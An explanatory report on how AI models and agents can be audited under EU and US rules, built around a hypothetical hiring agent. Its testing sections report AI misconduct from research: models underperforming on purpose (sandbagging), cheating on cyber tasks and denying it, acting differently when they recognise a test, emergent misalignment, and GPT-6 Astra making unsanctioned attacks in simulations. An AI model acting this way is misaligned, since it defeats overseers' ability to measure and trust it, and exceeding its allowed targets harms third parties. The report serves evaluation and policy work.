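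For the recruitment agent, this leaves out the firm's instructions, the tools, the memory and any approval step. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses the example of a claim many companies make, that the agent in use is the one they documented. Documentation of the model alone is not enough to check this claim, because an auditor would need to compare identifiers in the run records with the versions in force for the model, the tool descriptions and controls such as the approval step.

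The August draft, AI 200-2, is about designing evaluations. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for building a custom assessment (TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation"). An organisation puts a system through a set of "events" and collects data on the qualities it wants to measure. NIST explicitly includes agentic systems. In one event, the recruitment firm might have the agent rank pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. In another, the agent might process an application that contains hidden instructions.

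The method begins with the organisation's objectives and ends with a stage called "synthesize and interrogate", in which people interpret the results to support a decision, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The draft, as quoted by Zhao, warns that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". But custom assessments can make it hard for a customer to compare results, because two firms that sell similar agents may test different things.

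NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026, which supports industry standards and open protocols for agents, as well as research on agent security and identity. The initiative places no duties on anyone. Zhao reviewed drafts from several standards bodies as they stood in September 2026. The drafts Zhao could read set out what a system should record or make possible, but did not specify which records would prove or disprove a particular claim about an agent.

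### California's published frameworks

California's SB 53 is binding, but it applies to far fewer companies than the NIST framework is written for. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses only catastrophic risk, broadly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so it does not cover bias in hiring.

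The main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, secures model weights, responds to incidents and uses third parties to assess risks. It also covers risks from the developer's internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

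Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts, including the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which they involved third-party evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

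None of this requires an outside audit. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by reporting that. The law also lets developers remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

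SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which gives a future auditor criteria the company could be checked against. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that promises a particular test before release can therefore break the law by skipping it. But the company decides how demanding its promises are, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

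Without an auditor, a false statement could go unnoticed unless someone inside the company reports it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists extended whistleblower protections and a system for reporting critical safety incidents among the law's main elements. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature stated that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care, as well as on transparency.

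### New York's version, and the audit that both states left out

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

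New York's duties are similar to California's. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of developers, with the heaviest obligations on large developers, which must publish a risk framework and follow it. Developers must also file disclosures and report safety incidents. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

New York also gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. This could turn out to be the more important difference, because the department could use that power to specify what a framework or report must contain.

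According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original New York bill would have required large developers to send annual reports to the attorney general and hire third-party auditors to verify compliance. California's policy working group had also recommended third-party audits, but neither final law requires them. New York's legislators also removed the bill's whistleblower protections, so the state will have fewer ways than California to learn that a published statement is false.

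### What the FRONTIER Act would add

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would bring the audit back. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, as California does, and would set minimum requirements for the framework. These developers would also undergo an annual independent compliance audit, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors.

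This kind of compliance audit would check whether the developer did what it promised in its framework. An auditor could confirm that the company ran its tests, that the right people approved the release and that staff followed the security rules. These checks are useful, and auditors already do similar work in other industries, but they would not by themselves show that the tests were good enough to find a dangerous capability. How much the audit established would also depend heavily on how demanding the minimum requirements were, because if they were weak, a company could write a lenient framework and pass every year.

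The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, says it would set a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, preventing a patchwork of state rules. Developers would have an auditor and a single set of duties, but states could lose the power to require more of them.

### Federal tests under unpublished rules

The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) traces it to an order that President Trump issued in June 2026. The administration completed the framework on 1 August and previewed it to selected technology companies, but did not publish it. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House to ask for its release.

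The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

An outsider therefore cannot tell what it means for a model to have gone through this review. The government may have considered only cyberattacks or a wide range of dangers, and it may have set a strict standard or none. Test questions may need to stay secret so that developers cannot train models to pass them, but that does not easily justify withholding the whole framework from the public after showing it to some of the largest companies.

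The independence of the government's own experts is also in question. The White House reportedly asked officials at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is meant to be independent, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November (*AP sources*, 2026). Such an arrangement would give outsiders less reason to rely on the centre's test results, though it doesn't prove that anyone has altered them.

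### Seven assumptions behind the rules

The EU and US texts differ in legal force and scope, but both call for documents, tests, explanations, records and some form of review. Each of these gives substantive assurance only if certain assumptions are true. For example, a signed test report shows that the recruitment agent will treat applicants fairly in December only if the agent still behaves then as it did in the test.

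The texts rarely state these assumptions, and NIST's appendix shows that some of the drafters doubted them. In most cases, though, the duty applies even where the assumption behind it is weak.

The NIST framework and US laws do not always closely match the EU's requirements. Neither the NIST framework nor SB 53 requires automatic event logs like those under Article 12 of the AI Act. The nearest equivalents are NIST's subcategories on monitoring systems in use and tracking incidents. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies of documents they redact, but these help an inspector only if the inspector has the power to obtain them.

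Lawmakers could do much to make the last two assumptions in the table true by giving inspectors legal powers, money and protection from the companies they inspect. The other five depend at least partly on how models and agents work.

| Assumption | Where it appears in EU rules | Where it appears in US texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents capture what determines behaviour | AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation must demonstrate compliance | NIST Measure 2.9: the organisation explains, validates and documents the model |
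| 2. Tests predict behaviour in use | Article 9: testing before release against thresholds set in advance | NIST Measure 2.3: the organisation demonstrates performance in conditions similar to deployment |
| 3. Outputs can be explained | Articles 13 and 14: deployers and overseers must be able to interpret the output | NIST Measure 2.9: the organisation interprets the output in its context |
| 4. Actions can be recorded and attributed | Article 12: automatic logs over the system's lifetime | NIST Measure 2.4 and Manage 4.3: monitoring in use, and tracking of incidents and errors |
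| 5. The system stays what was assessed | Article 43: a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification | SB 53: a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model |
| 6. Inspectors can get the access they need | Article 74: authorities' access to documentation, data and, in limited cases, source code | SB 53: developers keep unredacted documents for five years |
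| 7. Inspectors are competent and independent | Article 43 and Annex VII: notified bodies assess some systems | NIST Measure 1.3: separate internal experts or independent assessors; FRONTIER Act (proposed): annual independent audit |

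## Technical documentation and what it can show about a trained model

An engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will carry from its drawings and the strength of its steel. Rules on technical documentation similarly assume that a file on how a developer built an AI system contains what determines the system's behaviour. In the recruitment agent, this assumption is hardest to defend for the model, because nobody wrote the procedure it uses to rank CVs.

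### Who writes the file, and how a reader could check it

Several teams at the developer usually contribute to a frontier model's technical documentation. Engineers know the architecture and the training settings, a data team knows where the text came from, and an evaluation team has the test results. Lawyers and policy staff often edit the final wording. Much of this information is lost unless someone records it at the time. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often see documenting their data as time-consuming and optional because they work quickly and on several projects at once.

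Some entries are much easier to check than others, and the easiest to check are often the least informative about behaviour.

| Entry in the file | How an inspector with full access could check it | What it suggests about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Examine the model's files | Which kinds of input it accepts, and how long |
| Computing power | Compare with hardware logs and bills | A rough level of capability |
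| Data sources | Compare with the stored data and download logs | Likely gaps, such as languages with little text |
| Training method | Read the code, settings and instructions to raters | What the developer was aiming for |
| Test results | Rerun the tests on the same version | Behaviour on similar inputs |
| Known limits | Compare with internal test and incident reports | Some of the failures to expect |

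Most readers can't do any of these checks because they see only the document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report from August 2026. They work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and call the review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers with this much access can judge whether a company's conclusions follow from the facts it states, but they have to trust that those facts are accurate.

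Published documents at least let outsiders compare versions. Anthropic published a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it three days later. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company clarified that its red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard, had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. Someone who read only the first version could have believed that Anthropic had tested the full system.

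### Four kinds of document

Companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely, and some system cards run to more than a hundred pages. The documents differ mainly in who reads them and who decides what they include.

| Document | Main readers | Typical contents | Who decides the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Authorities, on request | Design, data, training and tests | Lawmakers set a minimum |
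| Model card | People thinking of using the model | Short description of uses, training, results and limits | The developer |
| System card | The public | Longer account of tests and safeguards at release | The developer |
| Model Report | The EU's AI Office | Risk assessment, and reasons for accepting the remaining risk | The Code of Practice, for developers that signed it |

A developer may reuse the same test results in all four documents, but only the Model Report has to include an argument for a conclusion. A model card can be entirely accurate without including any claim that the model is safe enough for a particular purpose.

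Outsiders can measure only how complete a company's public documents are. A company that publishes little documentation may still have prepared a complete set for the AI Office, so a low transparency score doesn't show that it has broken the AI Act.

### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether the company discloses how much data it trained on. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond. The average score was 40.69 out of 100.

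Companies disclosed far more about what customers may do with a model than about how they built it. The average score was 69% for acceptable-use policies, 38% for basic information about the model, 26% for computing power and 15% for the properties of the training data. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points available for data, computing power and other resources. The overall average had been 58 the year before, but 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made others stricter, so the two years' averages are not directly comparable.

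IBM scored 95, so a company can publish nearly all of this. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, far less than a frontier model costs. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. They suggest that companies see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data.

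Public documentation of agents also has gaps, especially on safety. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used general-purpose agents. They relied on public sources and corrections from developers, and ran no tests of their own. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%). Only four agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. A customer of the other 26 would have had to rely on tests of the underlying model, if the developer published any.

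The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies' safety practices more broadly. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and companies' survey answers. Overall grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and grades for information sharing ranged from B+ to D-. Every company's information-sharing grade was at least as high as its overall grade. This is consistent with the idea that publishing is easier than changing how a company works, although the information-sharing grade also covers actions such as signing voluntary commitments.

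### Summaries of training data

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 for the public summaries of training content that the AI Act requires in an official template. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The requirement already applied to new models, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it.

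The researchers found four summaries, none for a frontier model. They also found a similar file for Microsoft's Phi-4, which the company had not labelled as the required summary. They scored all five documents on 242 questions drawn from the template, giving more weight to the important ones. One person scored each document and another checked the result. Transparency scores ranged from 33% for the Phi-4 file to 93% for Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss national initiative. Microsoft responded to the template's question about whether the developer trained on public data by writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

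Even the Apertus summary would not help an employer predict how the model treats applicants. Lawmakers wanted the summaries mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and a list of sources is a sensible requirement for that purpose.

### Why a complete training record would not be enough

Even if the developer gave the recruitment firm all the data, code, settings and random initial weights, the firm couldn't work out on paper how the model would rank a given CV. It could repeat the training at enormous cost, but it would still have to test the resulting model to find out.

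The training record contains the examples and the method for adjusting the weights, but it doesn't describe the general patterns that training produced. The model uses those patterns to handle inputs that were never in the data. They are hard to infer from the record because the effect of each small change to the weights depends on all the earlier changes.

Emergent misalignment shows how surprising the patterns can be. Researchers further trained, or fine-tuned, models on data with one narrow fault, such as computer code with security holes. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects. Experts surveyed before publication found this highly unexpected, according to Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who later produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

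According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have also produced emergent misalignment with harmless or unrelated training data, and the measured rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

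In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reader can predict from the training data. They fine-tuned 17 models on a total of 32 datasets and tested them with multiple-choice questions for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A forecaster saw a description of the model and a sample of the data, then estimated whether a particular failure would become clearly more common after training. The researchers balanced the test so that guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

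A purpose-built forecaster reached 69.7%. It uses one AI model to search the dataset for corrupting patterns and another to rate how strongly and how broadly those patterns push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour appeared in earlier training runs and how prone the model already was to it.

Reading the data therefore helps, and Chen and colleagues think that forecasts could one day assist outside auditors of training pipelines. But their forecaster was wrong about three times in ten, and its task was easier than auditing a frontier model. It could search all of each dataset, typically about 1,000 examples, whereas a frontier model's training data runs to trillions of tokens. It also had to answer only a yes-or-no question about a failure that someone had already named. The forecaster relied on results from models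 that the researchers had already trained and tested, so it did not reach even this accuracy from documents alone.

A training record can still show that a model did not learn certain things in training. If the developer's data ended in March, the model cannot have learned in training about a professional qualification introduced in June. The recruitment firm would then know to supply that information itself.

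### What reaches the recruitment firm

The firm needs facts about the model for its own technical file, and Annex XII of the AI Act lists the minimum that the developer must supply.

| What the firm would like to know | What Annex XII gives it | What the firm can do itself |
|---|---|---|
| What data shaped the model? | Type, origin and curation of the data | Very little |
| What did the developer reward in training? | Not listed | Look for patterns in the agent's answers |
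| Does the model treat men and women alike? | No test results | Test the finished agent on altered CVs |
| Had the model already seen the questions in a public bias test? | Not listed | Write new questions |

Annex XII entitles the firm to some facts that the public lacks. Six of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The developer must give the firm both, but neither helps much in assessing bias.

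The last row of the table affects how the firm should interpret its own test results. If a public set of questions about gender bias was in the training data, the model may have learned the expected answers, and a good score would be weak evidence of how it ranks real applicants. The firm can't search the training data to check, and none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their tests.

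Developers seldom volunteer the results the firm needs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that results on responsible-AI benchmarks are rare for frontier models and that there is no standardised data for tracking fairness over time. A different supplier might not disclose more. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents ran on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so many companies will have the same gaps in their files.

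Some of the information the firm wants may not exist, because the developer has probably never tested the model with the firm's instructions and scoring scale and an employer's job requirements. With full access to the developer's file, the firm would learn more about the model's origins, but it would still have to find out for itself how the agent ranks people. In an honest technical file, the firm would separate what it measured from what the developer told it, and list what it could not learn from either source.

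### The argument over paper compliance

People who defend documentation do not expect it to predict a model's behaviour. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the ways to verify compliance into controls, which include documents and management procedures, and tests. According to the paper, controls establish accountability and traceability, tests provide evidence of how the system performs, and an assessor needs both.

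Documents serve this purpose fairly well. A signed test report identifies the person who accepted the result. A template makes omissions visible, which is how Blankvoort and colleagues could tell that the Phi-4 file had no section on user data. A dated file also helps with later enforcement. If the recruitment firm wrote that it had tested the agent on applicants with career breaks, an authority that finds no such test has a simple case. Without the file, the authority would first have to establish what the firm had claimed.

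The main criticism is that producing the documents can replace checking the system. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". On this view, an organisation that expects an audit reshapes its work around records an auditor can check, whether or not those records capture what matters most.

Burnat and Davidson (2026) turn this criticism into an economic model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. A vendor chooses how open its product is to scrutiny and how much effort to put into preventing harm. Buyers insist on a minimum level of openness, such as a full set of documents. Regulators can penalise the vendor only if evidence of harm emerges. Openness beyond the minimum costs the vendor money and makes a penalty more likely, so the vendor provides only the minimum.

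In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 minus the vendor's effort, *e*. Effort costs the vendor *e*²/2, and the expected penalty is the probability of harm multiplied by *p*, the chance that evidence emerges. If *p* is fixed, the vendor minimizes its total cost, *e*²/2 + (0.6 − *e*)*p*, by setting *e* equal to *p*.

With only the minimum documents and no monitoring by the buyer, the vendor's effort, *p*, is about 0.18. A buyer that would find it very hard to change suppliers has little reason to monitor, and having such a buyer raises effort only to 0.23. The probability of harm is then 0.37, even though the vendor has met every documentation requirement. Making it easier to switch raises effort to 0.33. Adding strong independent audits raises it to 0.6, and the harm disappears.

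These numbers are illustrative, and the vendor stops at the minimum because the model includes no commercial reason to go further. Real companies sometimes have such a reason. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments may well ask for more than the law requires.

A developer can also meet a documentation requirement with accurate numbers that readers misunderstand. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models on public safety benchmarks, asking each question in several versions. When they counted only the worst answer to each question instead of the average, the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Either figure would be accurate in a technical file. In their survey of 21 people who had explored the online display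 of the results, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

Hiring tools are close to the weakest case in Burnat and Davidson's model, because the recruitment firm assesses its own agent and an employer that has rebuilt its hiring process around the agent has little to gain from finding fault with it. Burnat and Davidson prove that strong enough audit rights increase the vendor's effort no matter how hard it is for customers to leave. An authority could get some of this effect under the existing rules by picking out claims in the firm's file that look doubtful and testing them itself.

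## Testing behaviour and generalising from the results

Nobody can predict from a technical file how a model will rank a CV, so someone has to test the model. The AI Act requires both the recruitment firm and developers of systemic-risk models to carry out tests, on the assumption that behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use.

### Six steps, and the error that can enter at each

Suppose the firm wants to know whether its agent marks down applicants with career breaks. It would go through six steps.

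| Step | What the firm does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Define the risk | Decides what counts as marking down, such as a drop of five places among 60 | The definition captures something easier to measure than the real concern |
| Build tasks | Writes pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break | The pairs look unlike real applications, or resemble the model's training data |
| Draw out full ability | Gives the agent the tools, instructions and time it will have in use | A poor set-up makes the agent look less capable than it is |
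| Run | Has the agent rank each pair several times | Software crashes, or the developer updates the model halfway through |
| Score | Counts the pairs in which the break cost places | The scoring method misses failures or counts false ones |
| Infer | Estimates how often this will happen to real applicants | The firm treats its test CVs as if they were a sample of real ones |

Drawing out a model's full ability matters most when the risk is a dangerous skill. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, switched off the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's models to find out what the models could do without them. AISI warns that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them. An auditor checking a claim about the product on sale would leave the safeguards on.

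In the same evaluation, GPT-6 Astra had completed 11 of 12 tests when an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A reader who saw only "11 out of 12" would assume the model had failed once.

Scoring errors can be harder to notice. In July 2026, AISI reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). If the scoring software checks only the final answer, it records a cheat as a success. The developer then overestimates the model's skill and learns nothing about its tendency to cheat.

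Evaluators increasingly use language models as graders, which saves money but means the graders must be checked too. Emmerson and colleagues found that their two AI graders agreed with people about as well as the people agreed with each other, but one of the AI graders refused to score 12 of the sampled answers.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

Suppose the agent fails in a fraction *p* of all runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

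(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and the shortcut for calculating it is called the rule of three. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out any rate below the bound.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate the test leaves room for | Failures a day at a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
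| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer could therefore report 3,000 tests without a failure and still release a model that fails 1,000 times in a million runs a day. Rare failures matter much more for such a model than for a hiring tool that one employer uses on 60 applicants.

Supporting a modest claim takes a manageable number of tests. If the recruitment firm chose to require an impact ratio above 0.8 in 95 of every 100 test batches, it could support that claim at 95% confidence by testing 59 batches without a failure, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

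The calculation requires the test runs to be independent and to come from the same conditions as real use. If the firm ranks 30 CVs 100 times each, its 3,000 runs are not independent, because they cover only 30 applicants. The bound for other applicants is then closer to 3/30, or 10%. If the firm tests only tidy CVs in English, it has no bound for scanned CVs in Polish.

### When a model recognises a test

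Even a perfect copy of real applications would not satisfy the second condition if the model could tell it was being tested and behaved differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is a problem for anyone auditing an agent.

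Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that recognising a test changed models' behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions such as withholding information or secretly breaking rules, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models behaved better when their reasoning mentioned a test than when it did not, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models noticing the tests.

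A simplified calculation shows how much test recognition weakens the rule of three. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails the ones it recognises. Of 3,000 runs without a failure, only the 300 it didn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, or up to 10,000 failures a day at a million runs a day. If the model recognises every test, the tests give no upper bound, however many the developer runs. An auditor cannot simply correct for this, because nobody knows what percentage of tests a new model recognises.

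Awareness can also lead a model to do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave models multiplication problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when it had a reason to do well, but 34% after reading in a document that high scores would lead the developer to remove its arithmetic skills. In one of the 2025 tests, o3 read that a model that scored too high in chemistry would not be deployed, and it deliberately gave wrong answers. These experiments used contrived documents, so they show that models can sandbag, but not how often they do so in ordinary evaluations. The models are also old by now, and more capable ones are probably better at spotting tests and at hiding that they are sandbagging.

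Training rewards good behaviour in situations that resemble tests, so a model may have learned to behave better in those situations without intending to mislead its examiners. The recruitment firm can reduce this problem by running real past applications, with names changed, through the same software that its customers use. Someone with access to the weights can also look for signs of deception in the model's activations.

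### Which systemic risks the common benchmarks cover

A benchmark can be well built and still test for the wrong thing, as NIST also warns in its August draft on evaluation. The Code of Practice names four systemic risks that developers must assess: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many benchmark questions relate to each risk.

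The researchers reviewed the public documents of five large developers, picked five common benchmarks and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. Experts labelled 597 of them by hand, using the 13 capabilities and nine propensities (behavioural tendencies) in the Code. Of three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts' labels best, with agreement of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is chance. The researchers therefore used it to label the remaining questions.

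| Systemic risk | Relevant questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks because most of its questions concern false statements or bias. In MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the researchers counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a form of hallucination, but getting a date wrong, for example, is not manipulation. In the last row, 813 of the 844 questions concern misalignment with human values, and Prandi and colleagues say these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories. No question in the whole set tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research, or whether it would collude with other AI systems.

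These zeros apply to six mostly general benchmarks. The researchers did not count SecureBio, although they list it among the tests that developers use, and OpenAI and Anthropic both reported it. The study therefore shows that a developer cannot meet its duties with the best-known benchmarks alone, but not that developers had no tests for the worst risks.

Bias, the recruitment firm's main concern, is covered by over 56,000 questions, but 96.4% of them come from a single benchmark, BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes in ambiguous situations. It covers nine protected characteristics, largely as Western societies understand them. BBQ doesn't test how a model ranks people, so a model could do well on it and still rank applicants with career breaks too low.

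By September 2026 Emmerson and colleagues had assembled 19 public benchmarks, with 1,188 questions, that cover all four risks, though they say the coverage is still uneven. Because models may have memorised the original wording, they left it out of their final scores. They rephrased each question and also placed it in a simulated workplace, with documents, a conversation history and pressure to finish a task. These changes make the tests more like real use, but they can also change what a question tests. A human rater judged that only 83% of a sample of altered questions still tested the same harm, and the share was lowest for manipulation questions.

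### Long tasks, live tools and judgement

A test of a chatbot can end after one answer, but an agent may take a hundred steps, and its mistakes accumulate. If the recruitment agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it finishes a 20-step task without error only 82% of the time, and a 100-step task 37% of the time. Real agents correct some of their errors, so testers have to run the whole task to measure how often an agent completes it correctly.

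METR measures agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the agent completes half the time. The measure is intuitive, but long tasks are expensive to build and to try out on people. When it expanded its task set in January 2026, METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that there were few long tasks, that their human times were often guesses, and that the model was close to the top of the scale. If a law had imposed extra duties above a horizon of eight hours, nobody could have confidently said whether it covered this model.

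METR then added tasks that would take people far longer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that, on METR's original plot, the length of task that frontier models could complete doubled every four months. At that pace, the length would grow eightfold in a year, so a new set of tasks can soon become too easy.

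The report also covers tasks without a checkable answer. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Results like these depend on expert graders' opinions, and such graders are slow and costly and may disagree. Yet much of what an auditor would like to know about a hiring agent also has no checkable answer, such as whether it chose sensibly between two good candidates.

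Outside analysts have tested how reliable the time horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the scale is uneven. For an AI model, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

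Whether horizons predict performance at work is more contentious. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR-style horizons with what OpenAI and Google reported about AI use inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam derived the estimates from the models' scores on another index and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Horizons are still plausibly shorter at work, since tasks with neat, checkable answers leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

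Testing an agent also requires an environment for it to act in. A tester can connect the recruitment agent to a live email server and risk sending rejections to real people, or build an imitation and risk the agent noticing. This choice has become serious for cyber tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) mentions recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real, out-of-bounds targets although the testers had asked them only to complete an evaluation. AISI therefore had language models simulate every tool and response. In these simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The comparison is useful because all three models faced the same kind of simulation, but the rates in a real network could be higher or lower.

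### Testing one agent and deploying many

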